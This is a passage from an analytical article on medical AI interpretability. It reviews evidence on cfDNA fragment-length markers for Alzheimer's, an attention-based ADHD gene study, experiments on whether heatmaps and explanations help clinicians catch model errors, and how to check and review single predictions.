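| Cell of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell of origin | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The AUROC of 0.78 is the best evidence in the study because it comes from people who played no part in choosing the 11 measures, so any noise among those measures can't help predict who has the disease. If about half of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, a score unrelated to the disease would reach 0.78 or more in about one in a hundred such groups. The association is now fairly likely to be real for people recruited and sampled in the same way. Its strength is still very uncertain, because the plausible AUROCs range from 0.56, which would make the test nearly useless, to 0.95, which would make it excellent.

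Goodfire also claims that fragment length generalises better than the measures in earlier research, but the evidence for this is weaker. The intervals for fragment length and methylation overlap from 0.56 to 0.79. The difference could still be real, because both models scored the same 25 people, and someone who is hard to classify may lower both scores. Judging this requires an interval for the difference itself, which the post doesn't give, but the published intervals allow a rough estimate. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the difference of 0.23 has an interval from −0.09 to 0.55. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the lower end is almost exactly zero. Adding the other measures gives an even smaller gain, from 0.78 to 0.84, so it's too early to call the measures complementary.

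### Two readings of the Parkinson's result

The team then ran their final classifier on data from people with and without Parkinson's disease. It scored 0.51, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.62. They took this as a sign that the pattern is specific to Alzheimer's and might help tell the two diseases apart. The result does count against one rival explanation, that the classifier detects any disease that destroys nerve cells, because such a classifier should have scored the Parkinson's patients clearly above their controls.

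But a classifier that doesn't work on a new collection of samples would also score about 0.5. A classifier that had learned a difference in how the Oxford studies handled blood from patients and controls would do the same if the Parkinson's study handled both groups alike. The OPTIMA result is some evidence that the classifier works on new samples, but it comes from only 25 people in another Oxford project.

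To find out, researchers could recruit Alzheimer's patients, Parkinson's patients and healthy people at the same clinics and process all the blood together. If the classifier picked out only the Alzheimer's patients, the pattern would at least distinguish Alzheimer's from Parkinson's. A memory clinic would also need to know how well the 11 measures work on people whose memory problems could come from Alzheimer's, damaged blood vessels or depression. These people make up most of its difficult cases, and nobody has yet reported results for them.

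### Sample handling and other illnesses

Fragment length can easily change between blood collection and sequencing. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* compared seven DNA extraction kits and found that fragment size varied significantly between them. In 219 clinical samples, fragments were shorter in blood processed immediately than in archived samples, probably because blood cells in the archived samples had burst and released their own DNA. *Pre‐analytical optimization of cell‐free DNA and extracellular vesicle‐derived DNA for mutation detection* found significantly more cell-free DNA in blood that had stood at room temperature for 24 hours. Special collection tubes can prevent much of this. In samples from 23 healthy volunteers, fragments from blood kept in these tubes for up to 72 hours were about the same size as those from blood kept in ordinary tubes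 for up to an hour.

If patients' blood sat longer than controls' in both Oxford projects, the delay alone could produce the association. Goodfire doesn't report comparing how the two groups' blood was handled. As a precaution, the team did replace each measurement with its rank among the same person's 354 regions. These ranks stay the same if a delay lengthens the fragments equally in every region.

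Ranks can still change when a delay affects regions unequally. Suppose a fresh sample contains 100 fragments from region A, of which 20 are short, and 300 from region B, of which 54 are short. Region A ranks higher, with 20 per cent against 18. If burst cells then add 100 long fragments to each region, the shares become 10 per cent and 13.5 per cent, and region B ranks higher, although the patient's health has not changed. These numbers exaggerate the effect, but a classifier built on ranks could pick up a weaker version of it. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, a review, recommends checking how much technical effect remains after any such correction. The split-blood test suggested earlier for gene G would show whether a day's delay changes the classifier's score.

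Other illnesses are another possible explanation. In *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, Adleff, Annapragada and colleagues (2026) examined 1,576 people and found altered fragment patterns in many conditions, including vascular and autoimmune ones. Matching on age and sex doesn't ensure that Alzheimer's patients and controls have equally healthy blood vessels or take the same drugs. But Adleff and colleagues' classifier for liver disease responded little to other diseases, so disease-specific fragment patterns do seem possible.

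Research outside the two companies gives the broader idea some support. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, a study of 1,446 people, reports that fragment patterns detected Alzheimer's in a group of 645, though its public summary doesn't give the accuracy. It also found that the patterns change with age, which is one of the main differences between OPTIMA and the training group. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* compared 35 patients with 35 controls and found median fragment lengths of 167 and 165 letters, with a p-value of 0.451. This makes a large overall shortening in Alzheimer's unlikely, but it doesn't contradict a pattern based on comparing regions within a person.

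The researchers acknowledge in their limitations section that fragment length may predict Alzheimer's either because it tracks the disease or because it correlates with confounders, and that only experiments could establish a biological mechanism.

### The companies' interest and the larger studies

Prima Mente develops blood tests and Goodfire develops interpretability methods, so both gain if fragment length turns out to be a good marker. That commercial interest makes replication by someone else more valuable, though it doesn't make the result wrong. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Pleiades has an 89 per cent success rate at detecting early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, rising to 97 per cent when combined with protein markers. Those figures are for the full model, not the 11 measures, and "success rate" could mean several things. The same article says Pleiades demonstrates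 that fragment patterns can serve as a new class of marker, but it omits the caveats in the post. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the work from the beginning, because the training data is proprietary, according to *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*.

In January 2026 the team wrote that validation in larger cohorts was under way, but no results seem to have appeared by early October. They may come from SANDBOX, a British study of people referred to memory clinics. The Health Research Authority's *Project SANDBOX* lists a duration of three years and gives Ravi Solanki, a co-author of the Alzheimer's post, as the contact. According to MediWales, Prima Mente sponsors the study, Imperial College London leads it, and it is enrolling 1,000 patients. At least one site had barely begun, since NHS Lothian's *SANDBOX* page gives a start date of September 2026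 and lists the site as still in setup.

SANDBOX will examine epigenetic markers, but the public descriptions don't mention fragment length. If it does test the 11 measures, the researchers should fix the measures and their weights before they see any diagnoses. The study's new collection kits keep blood at room temperature. If every patient uses the same kit, the kit can't create a false difference between patients, but it might change fragment lengths enough to make a classifier fitted to the Oxford samples perform poorly. In that case, a poor score would not show that the original association was false.

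### An attention model of ADHD

The ADHD study began with an attractive finding and then undermined it. In *Rigorous validation of graph-based network analysis reappraises biologically coherent ADHD-associated transcriptomic modules*, Ali (2026) used public measurements of gene activity in the blood of 76 people, 39 with ADHD and 37 without. They included 16 pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had ADHD. The model was a graph attention network that links genes if their activity correlates or if the STRING database connects them. Its attention weights set how much each gene's representation draws on its neighbours.

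The original version of the analysis contained errors. Twins could be split between the training and validation data, gene selection used data from outside the training set, and variants of a single gene's RNA counted as separate genes. The results nevertheless looked biologically coherent. Five genes that earlier research had linked to immunity or blood platelets received high attention almost every time Ali trained the model, and removing any of them lowered the AUROC considerably.

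After Ali corrected the errors, attention favoured an almost entirely different set of genes. Only one of the five original genes, *RSAD2*, still appeared in the attention network, in two of five training runs, and removing it now raised the AUROC. Overall performance had changed much less, so a researcher who checked only the AUROC would not have noticed that the biological interpretation depended on the errors.

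### Why shuffled diagnoses scored above 0.5

Ali used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the people into five groups, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been tested. On one division chosen beforehand, the attention network had an average AUROC of 0.67, while five standard methods scored between 0.37 and 0.53. Over 20 different divisions, the network's average fell to 0.624. A similar network without attention averaged 0.599. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and Ali considers it fragile.

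The interval around the 0.624 is narrow and well above 0.5 (0.605 to 0.643). All 20 divisions reuse the same 76 people, so the interval shows only how much the result depends on the division, not how much it would change with other people.

For the permutation null, Ali trained ten models on the true diagnoses and then trained models on 150 sets of shuffled diagnoses. The real models averaged 0.644 and the shuffled ones 0.613. The published p-value of 0.327 implies that 49 of the 150 shuffled sets did at least as well as the true diagnoses. Ali kept the selected genes and the graph fixed throughout the shuffles. This would usually be a mistake, but it did no harm here because neither gene selection nor graph construction had used the diagnoses.

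Models trained on meaningless labels should have an AUROC of 0.5 on average. These scored higher because Ali used the same held-back group to decide when to stop training and to compute the final results. After each epoch, or full pass through the training data, the program computed the AUROC on that group, and it kept the version of the network with the highest value.

Each held-back group had only about 15 people, and in a group that small, the AUROC of a random score has a standard deviation of about 0.15. The better of two independent random scores averages 0.59, and the best of three averages 0.63. The shuffled models' 0.613 is therefore about what we would expect if the epochs, which closely resemble one another, amounted to between two and three independent tries. Ali names the choice of epoch as a probable cause of the high null and says that correcting it would have meant redoing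 every analysis with a separate group for choosing the epoch.

The permutation test remains fair, because the real and shuffled models had the same advantage. That advantage can still inflate the other scores, so 0.61 or so is a better baseline for the 0.624 than 0.5. The comparison on the single division also favoured the graph networks, because the five standard methods had no epochs to choose from.

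The study gives no good evidence that the model learned anything about ADHD. Blood might still contain a signal that a sample of 76 people is too small to detect. Ali estimates, as a rough guide, that about 159 people would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect implied by an AUROC of 0.624. That number is probably too low, because the choice of epoch inflated the 0.624. If the real advantage over chance is about 0.03, the gap between the true and shuffled diagnoses, the same formula gives around 1,300 people in each group.

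### Attention compared with SHAP and permutation importance

A model that predicts nothing useful still relies on some of its inputs, so we can test whether attention identifies them. Ali scored 475 genes in three ways: by the average attention on the gene's links, by SHAP, and by permutation importance, which is the fall in AUROC when one gene's values are shuffled among the held-back people. Attention had a rank correlation of −0.35 with permutation importance and −0.22 with SHAP. Permutation importance and SHAP agreed weakly, at 0.27.

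None of attention's top 20 genes were in the top 20 of either other method. This adds little evidence, because two random lists of 20 from 475 genes share less than one gene on average. When Ali looked only at the top 100 genes, the correlation between attention and permutation importance became −0.57. Part of that could come from how the genes were selected. If the comparison includes genes that rank high on at least one of the two lists, most of them will rank high on only one, and even unrelated rankings will appear negatively correlated.

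Several of the genes with high attention correlated with markers of many unrelated types of blood cell. Ali suggests that the attention weights may reflect a technical property, such as the amount of RNA in each sample, or the connections in the graph. The graph is a serious candidate because, in a standard graph attention network, a gene's attention weights over its neighbours add up to 1. With 4 neighbours they average 0.25 and with 40 they average 0.025, whatever the diagnosis. Shuffling a gene with 40 neighbours also disturbs more of the network, which can give it a higher permutation importance. The number of neighbours could therefore produce a negative correlation between attention and permutation importance by itself. Comparing only genes with similar numbers of neighbours would test this.

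The study can't show whether attention is informative in general. Permutation importance measures lost accuracy, and this model had no demonstrable accuracy, so many of the permutation scores are probably noise. SHAP doesn't need accurate predictions, and the −0.22 is some evidence that attention was a poor guide to what this network used. But a network that had found a real signal might have concentrated its attention on the genes that carried it. In the 2019 experiments on hospital notes, attention mattered much more where a few words revealed the diagnosis.

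A dry run with a planted signal would be a better test. Ali could shuffle the diagnoses, raise the activity of five chosen genes in everyone now labelled as having ADHD, train the network until it separated the groups, and then check whether attention highlighted those five genes.

### Looking for the genes without the model

Ali also compared the activity of each gene directly between people with and without ADHD. After correction for the number of genes, no gene differed significantly among all 76 people or among the 44 who had no twin in the study, even at a false discovery rate of 10 per cent. The two comparisons shared only two of their 20 highest-ranked genes, although the 44 people were among the 76.

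Comparing each twin who had ADHD with the one who didn't also produced no significant gene. Identical twins share nearly all their DNA as well as their age and sex, so these could not easily have accounted for a difference between them. But there were only 16 pairs, and if the study tested 10,000 genes, a single affected gene would need an average difference about 1.7 times its standard deviation across pairs to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Most diseases change gene activity in blood by much less, so the result makes a large effect unlikely but does not rule out smaller ones.

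Testing pathways instead of genes didn't help. The SHAP ranking pointed to three pathways at a lenient threshold, and the other two rankings pointed to none.

A broken analysis would also find nothing, so Ali checked two sets of genes whose members are known to rise and fall together in blood. They did so here, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.69. This shows that the measurements were sound, but not that the network could have detected a disease. Predicting each person's sex would be a better positive control. The public data don't include sex, but Ali could infer it from genes on the Y chromosome and test whether the model predicts it from the other genes. The missing sex records also matter because ADHD diagnoses are more common in males, and removing the Y-chromosome genes, as Ali did, leaves other genes whose activity differs between the sexes.

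Ali describes five null results as converging. Three are the importance rankings, which differ on what the model used and don't test whether ADHD leaves a trace in the blood. The other two are comparisons of gene activity that use data from the same people. Ali also suggests that ADHD is a name for several biologically different conditions whose effects cancel out in a mixed group. This is plausible but untested, because the data don't include subtypes.

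### The two cases by check

In the table, "not done" includes checks that the researchers may have run without reporting them.

| Check | Fragment length in Alzheimer's | Attention-ranked genes in ADHD |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model rely on the pattern? | Partly done: attributions point to length, but no reported test altered it | Failed: attention ran opposite to SHAP and permutation importance |
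| Is the pattern stable? | Passed, within one group of 81 people | Failed: correcting the analysis replaced almost all the genes |
| Does the result beat a permutation null? | Not done | Failed: p = 0.327 |
| Do single features pass correction for multiple tests? | Not done | Failed, including among twins |
| Does it hold in an independent cohort? | Passed, with 25 people and a wide interval | Not done |
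| Does it beat rival measures or models? | Undecided: higher score, overlapping intervals | Undecided: the comparison favoured the graph networks |
| Are confounders ruled out? | Partly done: age and sex matched, sample handling open | Partly done: similar blood-cell markers, sex not recorded |
| Is it specific to the disease? | Undecided: 0.51 on Parkinson's data has more than one explanation | Not done |
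| Does an experiment support a causal claim? | Not done | Not done |

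## Whether highlights help people catch wrong predictions

A doctor reading one patient's X-ray has only a few minutes to check a highlighted pattern, while researchers can take months to check one with new cohorts and laboratory experiments. Developers show her a highlight next to the model's prediction, hoping that seeing why the model made it will help her accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones. For example, a radiologist who sees that a "pneumonia" prediction came from a scanner mark should ignore the prediction. Testing the model can't show whether she will, so researchers have run experiments on people.

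### What an experiment has to compare

Decisions made with highlights should be better than those of the person alone, the model alone, and the person shown predictions without explanations. If people with highlights do better only than people who had no help, the predictions alone may explain the improvement. If they also do better than people who saw only predictions, but not better than the model, the highlights may just have led them to copy a model that is more accurate than they are. Researchers call it complementary performance when a person and a model together do better than either alone.

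In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting a wrong answer means giving the right one. The person's accuracy with the model's help is therefore

$$\text{accuracy}=a\,r+(1-a)\,w$$

where a is the share of the model's outputs that are right, r is the share of right outputs the person accepts, and w is the share of wrong outputs the person rejects. Suppose a model is right about 90 of 100 patients, and a doctor catches half of its ten errors. She does better than the model only if she overrules fewer than five of its 90 right answers.

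Accuracy can also rise while people catch fewer errors, as long as they accept enough additional correct predictions. Some studies can't detect this. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, a limitation it acknowledges, so anything that made people trust the advice more would have improved their accuracy.

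Testing deliberately wrong explanations also helps. In a study of insulin doses, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the contribution scores among the factors without telling the clinicians. If clinicians do equally well with shuffled explanations, the content of the real ones isn't helping them.

### Results across many experiments

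The best summary of the evidence is Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of 33 studies, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. People who saw predictions with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.28 to 0.76), but better than people who saw predictions alone by only 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16). If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, predictions and explanations together add about five points, and the explanations add about one.

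Even that may be too high. The 17 studies with a low risk of bias averaged an effect of 0.05, with an interval that included zero, while the four with a high risk averaged 0.28. Without those four, the overall effect was 0.07 and no longer statistically significant. Feature attributions, which include heatmaps, had an effect of 0.11, but the differences between types of explanation were small enough to be due to chance.

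Haag measured only accuracy, so an effect near zero could mean that people ignored the explanations, or that they accepted more right predictions and more wrong ones, and the gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. The average also combines very different tasks, and explanations might help a good deal on some of them.

Even when explanations aren't involved, a person and a model working together seldom do better than both the person alone and the model alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people with a model's help beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the person or the model alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

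In an experiment reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely more on the predictions but did not make their decisions more accurate. Much of the extra reliance occurred when the prediction was wrong. This finding comes from an exploratory analysis, and it may not apply to heatmaps because fluent prose may be more persuasive.

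### How the doubts began

Earlier studies found that explanations improved decisions, but only where the model alone outperformed both the person alone and the person working with the model. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore used a model about as accurate as their participants. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews with influential words highlighted, and answering logic questions accompanied by written explanations.

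People shown the model's predictions achieved complementary performance, but adding explanations didn't improve it. The explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong, so r rose and w fell in the formula above.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested highlights in the case where they should be most useful, when a model relies on the wrong thing. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

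Participants first diagnosed two patients without help, with an accuracy of 73 per cent. They then saw six patients, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. A random half of the participants also saw image explanations.

| Help given | Change in accuracy from baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
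| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet the explanations recovered only about 2.3 of the 11.3 lost points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2.

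The study clearly shows that a biased model harms diagnosis. Its evidence on explanations is weaker, because the interval includes effects large enough to recover more than half of the loss. The participants also weren't radiologists, who might be quicker to recognise a highlight on bone as a bad sign.

### Heatmaps in the hands of specialists

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence in favour of heatmaps. In one experiment, workers at a Siemens factory looked for defects in pictures of electronic products. In another, 113 American radiologists looked for lesions on chest X-rays. Everyone saw a score from the model, and a random half also saw a heatmap. The table gives average percentages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on normal and abnormal images, each calculated separately.

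| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Right predictions accepted | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

The model alone had a balanced accuracy of 95.6 per cent on the products and 82.2 per cent on the X-rays, so both groups with heatmaps did slightly better than the model on average. Neither experiment included people working without a model, so we can't tell whether this was complementary performance.

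With heatmaps, the factory workers accepted more right predictions and rejected more wrong ones, without taking longer. The radiologists became more accurate overall but rejected fewer wrong predictions. If a model were right about 900 of 1,000 X-rays, these rates imply that heatmaps would lead radiologists to accept 87 more right predictions, but the number of wrong predictions they accepted would also rise, from 42 to 49. Their accuracy would increase by eight percentage points. The increase in accepted errors might be due to chance, but the study provides no evidence that heatmaps help radiologists catch errors.

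Other studies of specialists have found smaller gains. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), explanations raised the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9 per cent with predictions alone to 82.7 per cent. Of these dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 didn't change.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent alone, 87.7 per cent with predictions, and 88.5 per cent with both predictions and heatmaps. The gain from adding heatmaps wasn't statistically significant, and it could have come from looking at the scans again, since the neurosurgeons saw the heatmaps in the third round. The review rated only eight of its 51 studies at low risk of bias.

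An explanation may also help some people and harm others. Cau and Spano (2025) found that when a model was wrong and had low confidence, explanations reduced overreliance among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking but increased it among people who do. This is the opposite of what one might expect, so the result especially needs replication.

### Explanations that let people verify the answer

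*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that results differ so much between tasks because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which is useful to an engineer but usually doesn't help a doctor judge whether the answer is right.

A maze shows how an explanation can help someone catch a wrong prediction. Suppose a model claims that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, a person must either trust the claim or solve the maze herself. If the model draws the path, she can check whether it crosses a wall. Checking a path is much faster than finding one, so she can accept the right answers and save her effort for the mazes the model gets wrong. This can produce complementary performance, where the person and the model together do better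 than either alone, even if the model is less accurate than she is.

A valid path proves that the maze has a solution, but a path that crosses a wall doesn't prove that the maze has none. If the model claims that one of three exits is the nearest, a path to that exit isn't enough to verify the claim. Fok and Weld predict that showing the shortest path to each exit would help.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. The explanation allowed verification in five, and people achieved complementary performance in all five. In 21 of the others, people with explanations failed to achieve it. In the last three, including two from Bansal and colleagues, people achieved it with explanations, but also with only predictions and confidence scores. Verifiability therefore fits all 29 results, but Fok and Weld appear to have decided which explanations allow verification when the results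 were already public. A stronger test would have people who don't know the results make that judgment.

### A highlighted lung region

A heatmap on an X-ray helps a radiologist check a model's prediction, but less than a drawn path helps someone check the solution to a maze. If the model predicts a lesion and highlights a spot, she can look there and may see that it is a rib crossing a blood vessel. If the model predicts no lesion, no highlighted spot can confirm that, so she has to read the whole image.

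The two experiments by Senoner and colleagues fit this difference fairly well. Factory workers with heatmaps could compare the highlighted part with a picture of a faultless product, and they caught more of the model's errors. The radiologists had no such picture. They found 90.4 per cent of lesions with or without heatmaps, so they improved only on healthy chests. The published averages imply that false alarms there fell from about 32 to 23 in every 100. A heatmap can't verify that a chest is healthy, so the radiologists may have just trusted the model more. Their lower rate of rejecting wrong predictions also suggests this.

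The heatmap also has to highlight the right place. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven kinds of heatmap with radiologists at locating ten common findings. Even the best heatmap method, GradCAM, did worse than the radiologists. Radiologists also did much better than heatmaps in the later test by Chapagai and colleagues, described above.

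GradCAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complex shapes, which are presumably also the ones a tired doctor is most likely to miss. It also located findings less accurately when the model was less confident, which is when a doctor most needs help.

As with the boxes drawn around objects in photographs, a heatmap may be faithful even if it matches radiologists poorly. But a doctor who sees a highlight in the wrong place can't tell whether the prediction, the heatmap or both are wrong. Fok and Weld point out that the prediction may be right even when the explanation looks wrong, so rejecting the prediction could be a mistake. A doctor who ignores the explanation instead has to read the image from scratch, which saves no time.

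They also argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. If a separate program highlighted a lesion that the model had never used, the highlight would misrepresent how the model made its prediction, but the radiologist could still look at the spot, see the lesion and use it in the diagnosis.

### A list of risk factors

Lists of risk factors give people the least help in checking a prediction. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30 per cent chance of returning to hospital within a month, and lists his age of 81, his kidney disease and his three earlier admissions as the main reasons. The doctor can confirm all of these from the patient's records and still not know whether 30 per cent is right, because the outcome hasn't happened yet and depends partly on things that nobody has recorded.

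A list of the factors behind a prediction can expose an absurd reason, such as the patient's record number. More often, the reasons are sensible but the prediction is still wrong. Fok and Weld list several experiments that used feature importance to help people predict reoffending, income or loan defaults, and in none of them did the person and the model together do better than either alone. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of explanations in clinical software, adds that clinicians may mistake the listed factors for causes. They might then try to lower a patient's risk by changing a factor that is correlated with the risk but doesn't cause it.

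### The effort of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking a prediction against its benefit, whereas some researchers have attributed overreliance to biases that people can't easily overcome. They tested this with mazes in which a simulated model predicted which of four exits was correct. They varied the difficulty by changing the size of the mazes, and showed different kinds of explanation. Explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking easier.

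A calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose the model is wrong one time in five and each wrong answer loses a participant 20 pence. A check that catches every error then saves 4 pence per answer on average. Few people would spend three minutes solving a large maze for that, but many would spend ten seconds following a drawn path. The drawn path makes little difference in a tiny maze, which is already easy to solve.

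This is evidence against the view that explanations never reduce overreliance, but it supports the verifiability argument. It also suggests that people have little reason to check very accurate models. If the model is wrong only one time in 100, the same check is worth a fifth of a penny. In medicine, a doctor who skips the check saves effort, but the patient suffers most of the harm from an error.

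Clinicians seem to limit their effort in a similar way. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 interview study in HIV care, one clinician expected to open an explanation when the model's risk estimate differed from their own, but probably not when the two agreed. Checking only disagreements saves time but misses cases where the clinician and the model make the same mistake.

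A person can be right to accept a prediction that turns out to be wrong. Suppose a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time, a model is right 95 per cent of the time, and nothing distinguishes the cases the model gets wrong. Her best policy is to accept every prediction, even though that means accepting all of the model's errors. Fok and Weld therefore recommend judging whether a person relies on the model when it is more likely to be right than she is, instead of judging each decision by its outcome. Researchers should still report how many errors people accept, but that number alone doesn't show that people are deciding badly.

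### The dispute over single clinical decisions

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that current explanations can support decisions about individual patients. They recommend testing the model thoroughly, both on data like its training data and at other sites, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. They also caution against requiring explanations for models in clinical use, which is different from requiring a person to review the decision. According to Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, Saporta and colleagues similarly concluded from their heatmap comparison that saliency maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions.

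Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing the model's reasoning. Human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments either, and we rely on them anyway. This is a fair answer to critics who demand perfect faithfulness. But a doctor can ask a colleague follow-up questions and may know from experience when that colleague tends to be wrong, whereas she can do neither with a heatmap.

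Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its inputs changed. This knowledge of the model could help a doctor explain her reasoning to a patient, but it doesn't necessarily help her recognise the model's errors. Fok and Weld's list includes two tasks studied by Wang and Yin, and explanations didn't produce complementary performance in either.

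Their main evidence on accuracy is the radiologist experiment. They quote its general conclusion that experts with heatmaps were more likely to follow right predictions and to overrule wrong ones. The radiologists' figures support only the first half, since those with heatmaps overruled fewer wrong predictions. The experiment is good evidence that heatmaps can improve average accuracy, but not that they protect patients from the model's errors.

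The two sides disagree less about audits. Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions and accept that explanations can help people debug and audit models. An auditor can look at hundreds of heatmaps, notice that many highlight the same corner, and have an engineer paint over that corner to see whether the predictions change. She can use the heatmaps to choose what to test, without having to decide from one image. However, the experiments on planted shortcuts showed that heatmaps may not reveal a problem that nobody suspects.

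The testing that Ghassemi and colleagues recommend shows how often a model is right better than a heatmap does, but it can't identify the patients for whom the model is wrong. If a model is right for 90 per cent of patients at a hospital, a doctor there still doesn't know whether the patient in front of her is among the other 10 per cent. To find out, she needs evidence she can check herself, such as a lesion she can see at the highlighted spot, an earlier X-ray or the patient's temperature.

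## Checking a single prediction before acting on it

Someone who has to act on one prediction can work through a short procedure, even though she can't repeat months of validation. She should stop when no further check could change her decision.

1. Judge the case first and write the judgement down. Once a doctor has seen "pneumonia" and a bright patch on the left lung, she can't tell what she would have thought without them. If she reads the X-ray first and the model then agrees, its output is a second opinion and hasn't shaped her own.
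2. Confirm that the input is valid and resembles the cases on which the developers tested the model. It should belong to the right person and use the right units. A model will return an output even if someone types a monthly income into the box for yearly income, and an explanation method will still highlight something. A model tested only on adults may also fail on a child without any warning.
3. Look up how often the model is wrong in such cases when it gives this particular output. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and a model detects 90 of them but also raises 90 false alarms. It is right about 900 of the 1,000 patients. Yet a "pneumonia" prediction is right only half the time, while "no pneumonia" is right 99 per cent of the time.
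4. Check the highlighted finding at its source, by looking at the scan without the coloured overlay, opening the original record or repeating the measurement. If red cells burst in a blood sample, for example, they release potassium, and the laboratory reports a high level that the patient doesn't have. A new sample would reveal this, but a list of important features wouldn't.
5. Look for contrary evidence outside the highlight. The highlight draws attention to what the model seems to have used, so she should ask what she would expect to find if the prediction were wrong, and look for that.
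6. Change the highlighted input and rerun the model, if the software allows it. She should also change an unhighlighted input by a similar amount for comparison. This perturbation test checks only what the model relied on. She should use a test copy, so that the altered data don't end up in someone's record.
7. Get a second test or opinion if the decision needs more certainty than she has so far. How much it needs depends on the gain from acting correctly and the loss from acting wrongly, as in the threshold derived earlier. A second reader shouldn't see the model's output first, because he might then repeat its mistake.
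8. Record the first judgement, the model's output and version, the checks, the decision and, later, the outcome. Without the outcome, nobody can find out whether overruling the model helped.

### When review improves accuracy

Suppose reviewers look at all 1,000 predictions from the pneumonia model. They correct 20 of its 100 errors but overturn 45 of its 900 right answers. That leaves 900 + 20 − 45 = 875 right decisions, so review lowers accuracy from 90 to 87.5 per cent.

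In a yes-or-no decision, review raises accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. If a is again the model's accuracy, r the share of its right outputs she accepts and w the share of its wrong ones she rejects, the condition is

$$(1-a)\,w>a\,(1-r)\quad\text{or}\quad\frac{w}{1-r}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, the right-hand side is 9, so the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one. These reviewers overruled 20 per cent of the wrong outputs and 5 per cent of the right ones, a ratio of only 4. If the model were right 99 per cent of the time, they would need a ratio above 99. When there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer can also replace one wrong answer with another, so w should count only the errors she replaces with the right answer.

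The total can hide differences between the two kinds of prediction. Suppose the overrides divide as follows.

| Model's output | Right | Wrong | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Change in right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 90 | 90 | 18 | 5 | +13 |
| No pneumonia | 810 | 10 | 2 | 40 | −38 |
| All | 900 | 100 | 20 | 45 | −25 |

If the hospital reviewed only the "pneumonia" predictions, accuracy would rise to 91.3 per cent. But accuracy gives equal weight to a missed pneumonia and a false alarm. By overruling "pneumonia" predictions, the reviewers avoided 18 false alarms but missed 5 cases, which is worthwhile only if a missed case is less than 3.6 times as bad as a false alarm. By overruling "no pneumonia" predictions, they found 2 cases but raised 40 false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a missed case is more than 20 times as bad. If the hospital considers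 a missed case ten times as bad, the reviewers did more harm than good by overruling either kind of prediction. The hospital could then require a second test before anyone overrules the model.

### Measuring review from logged overrides

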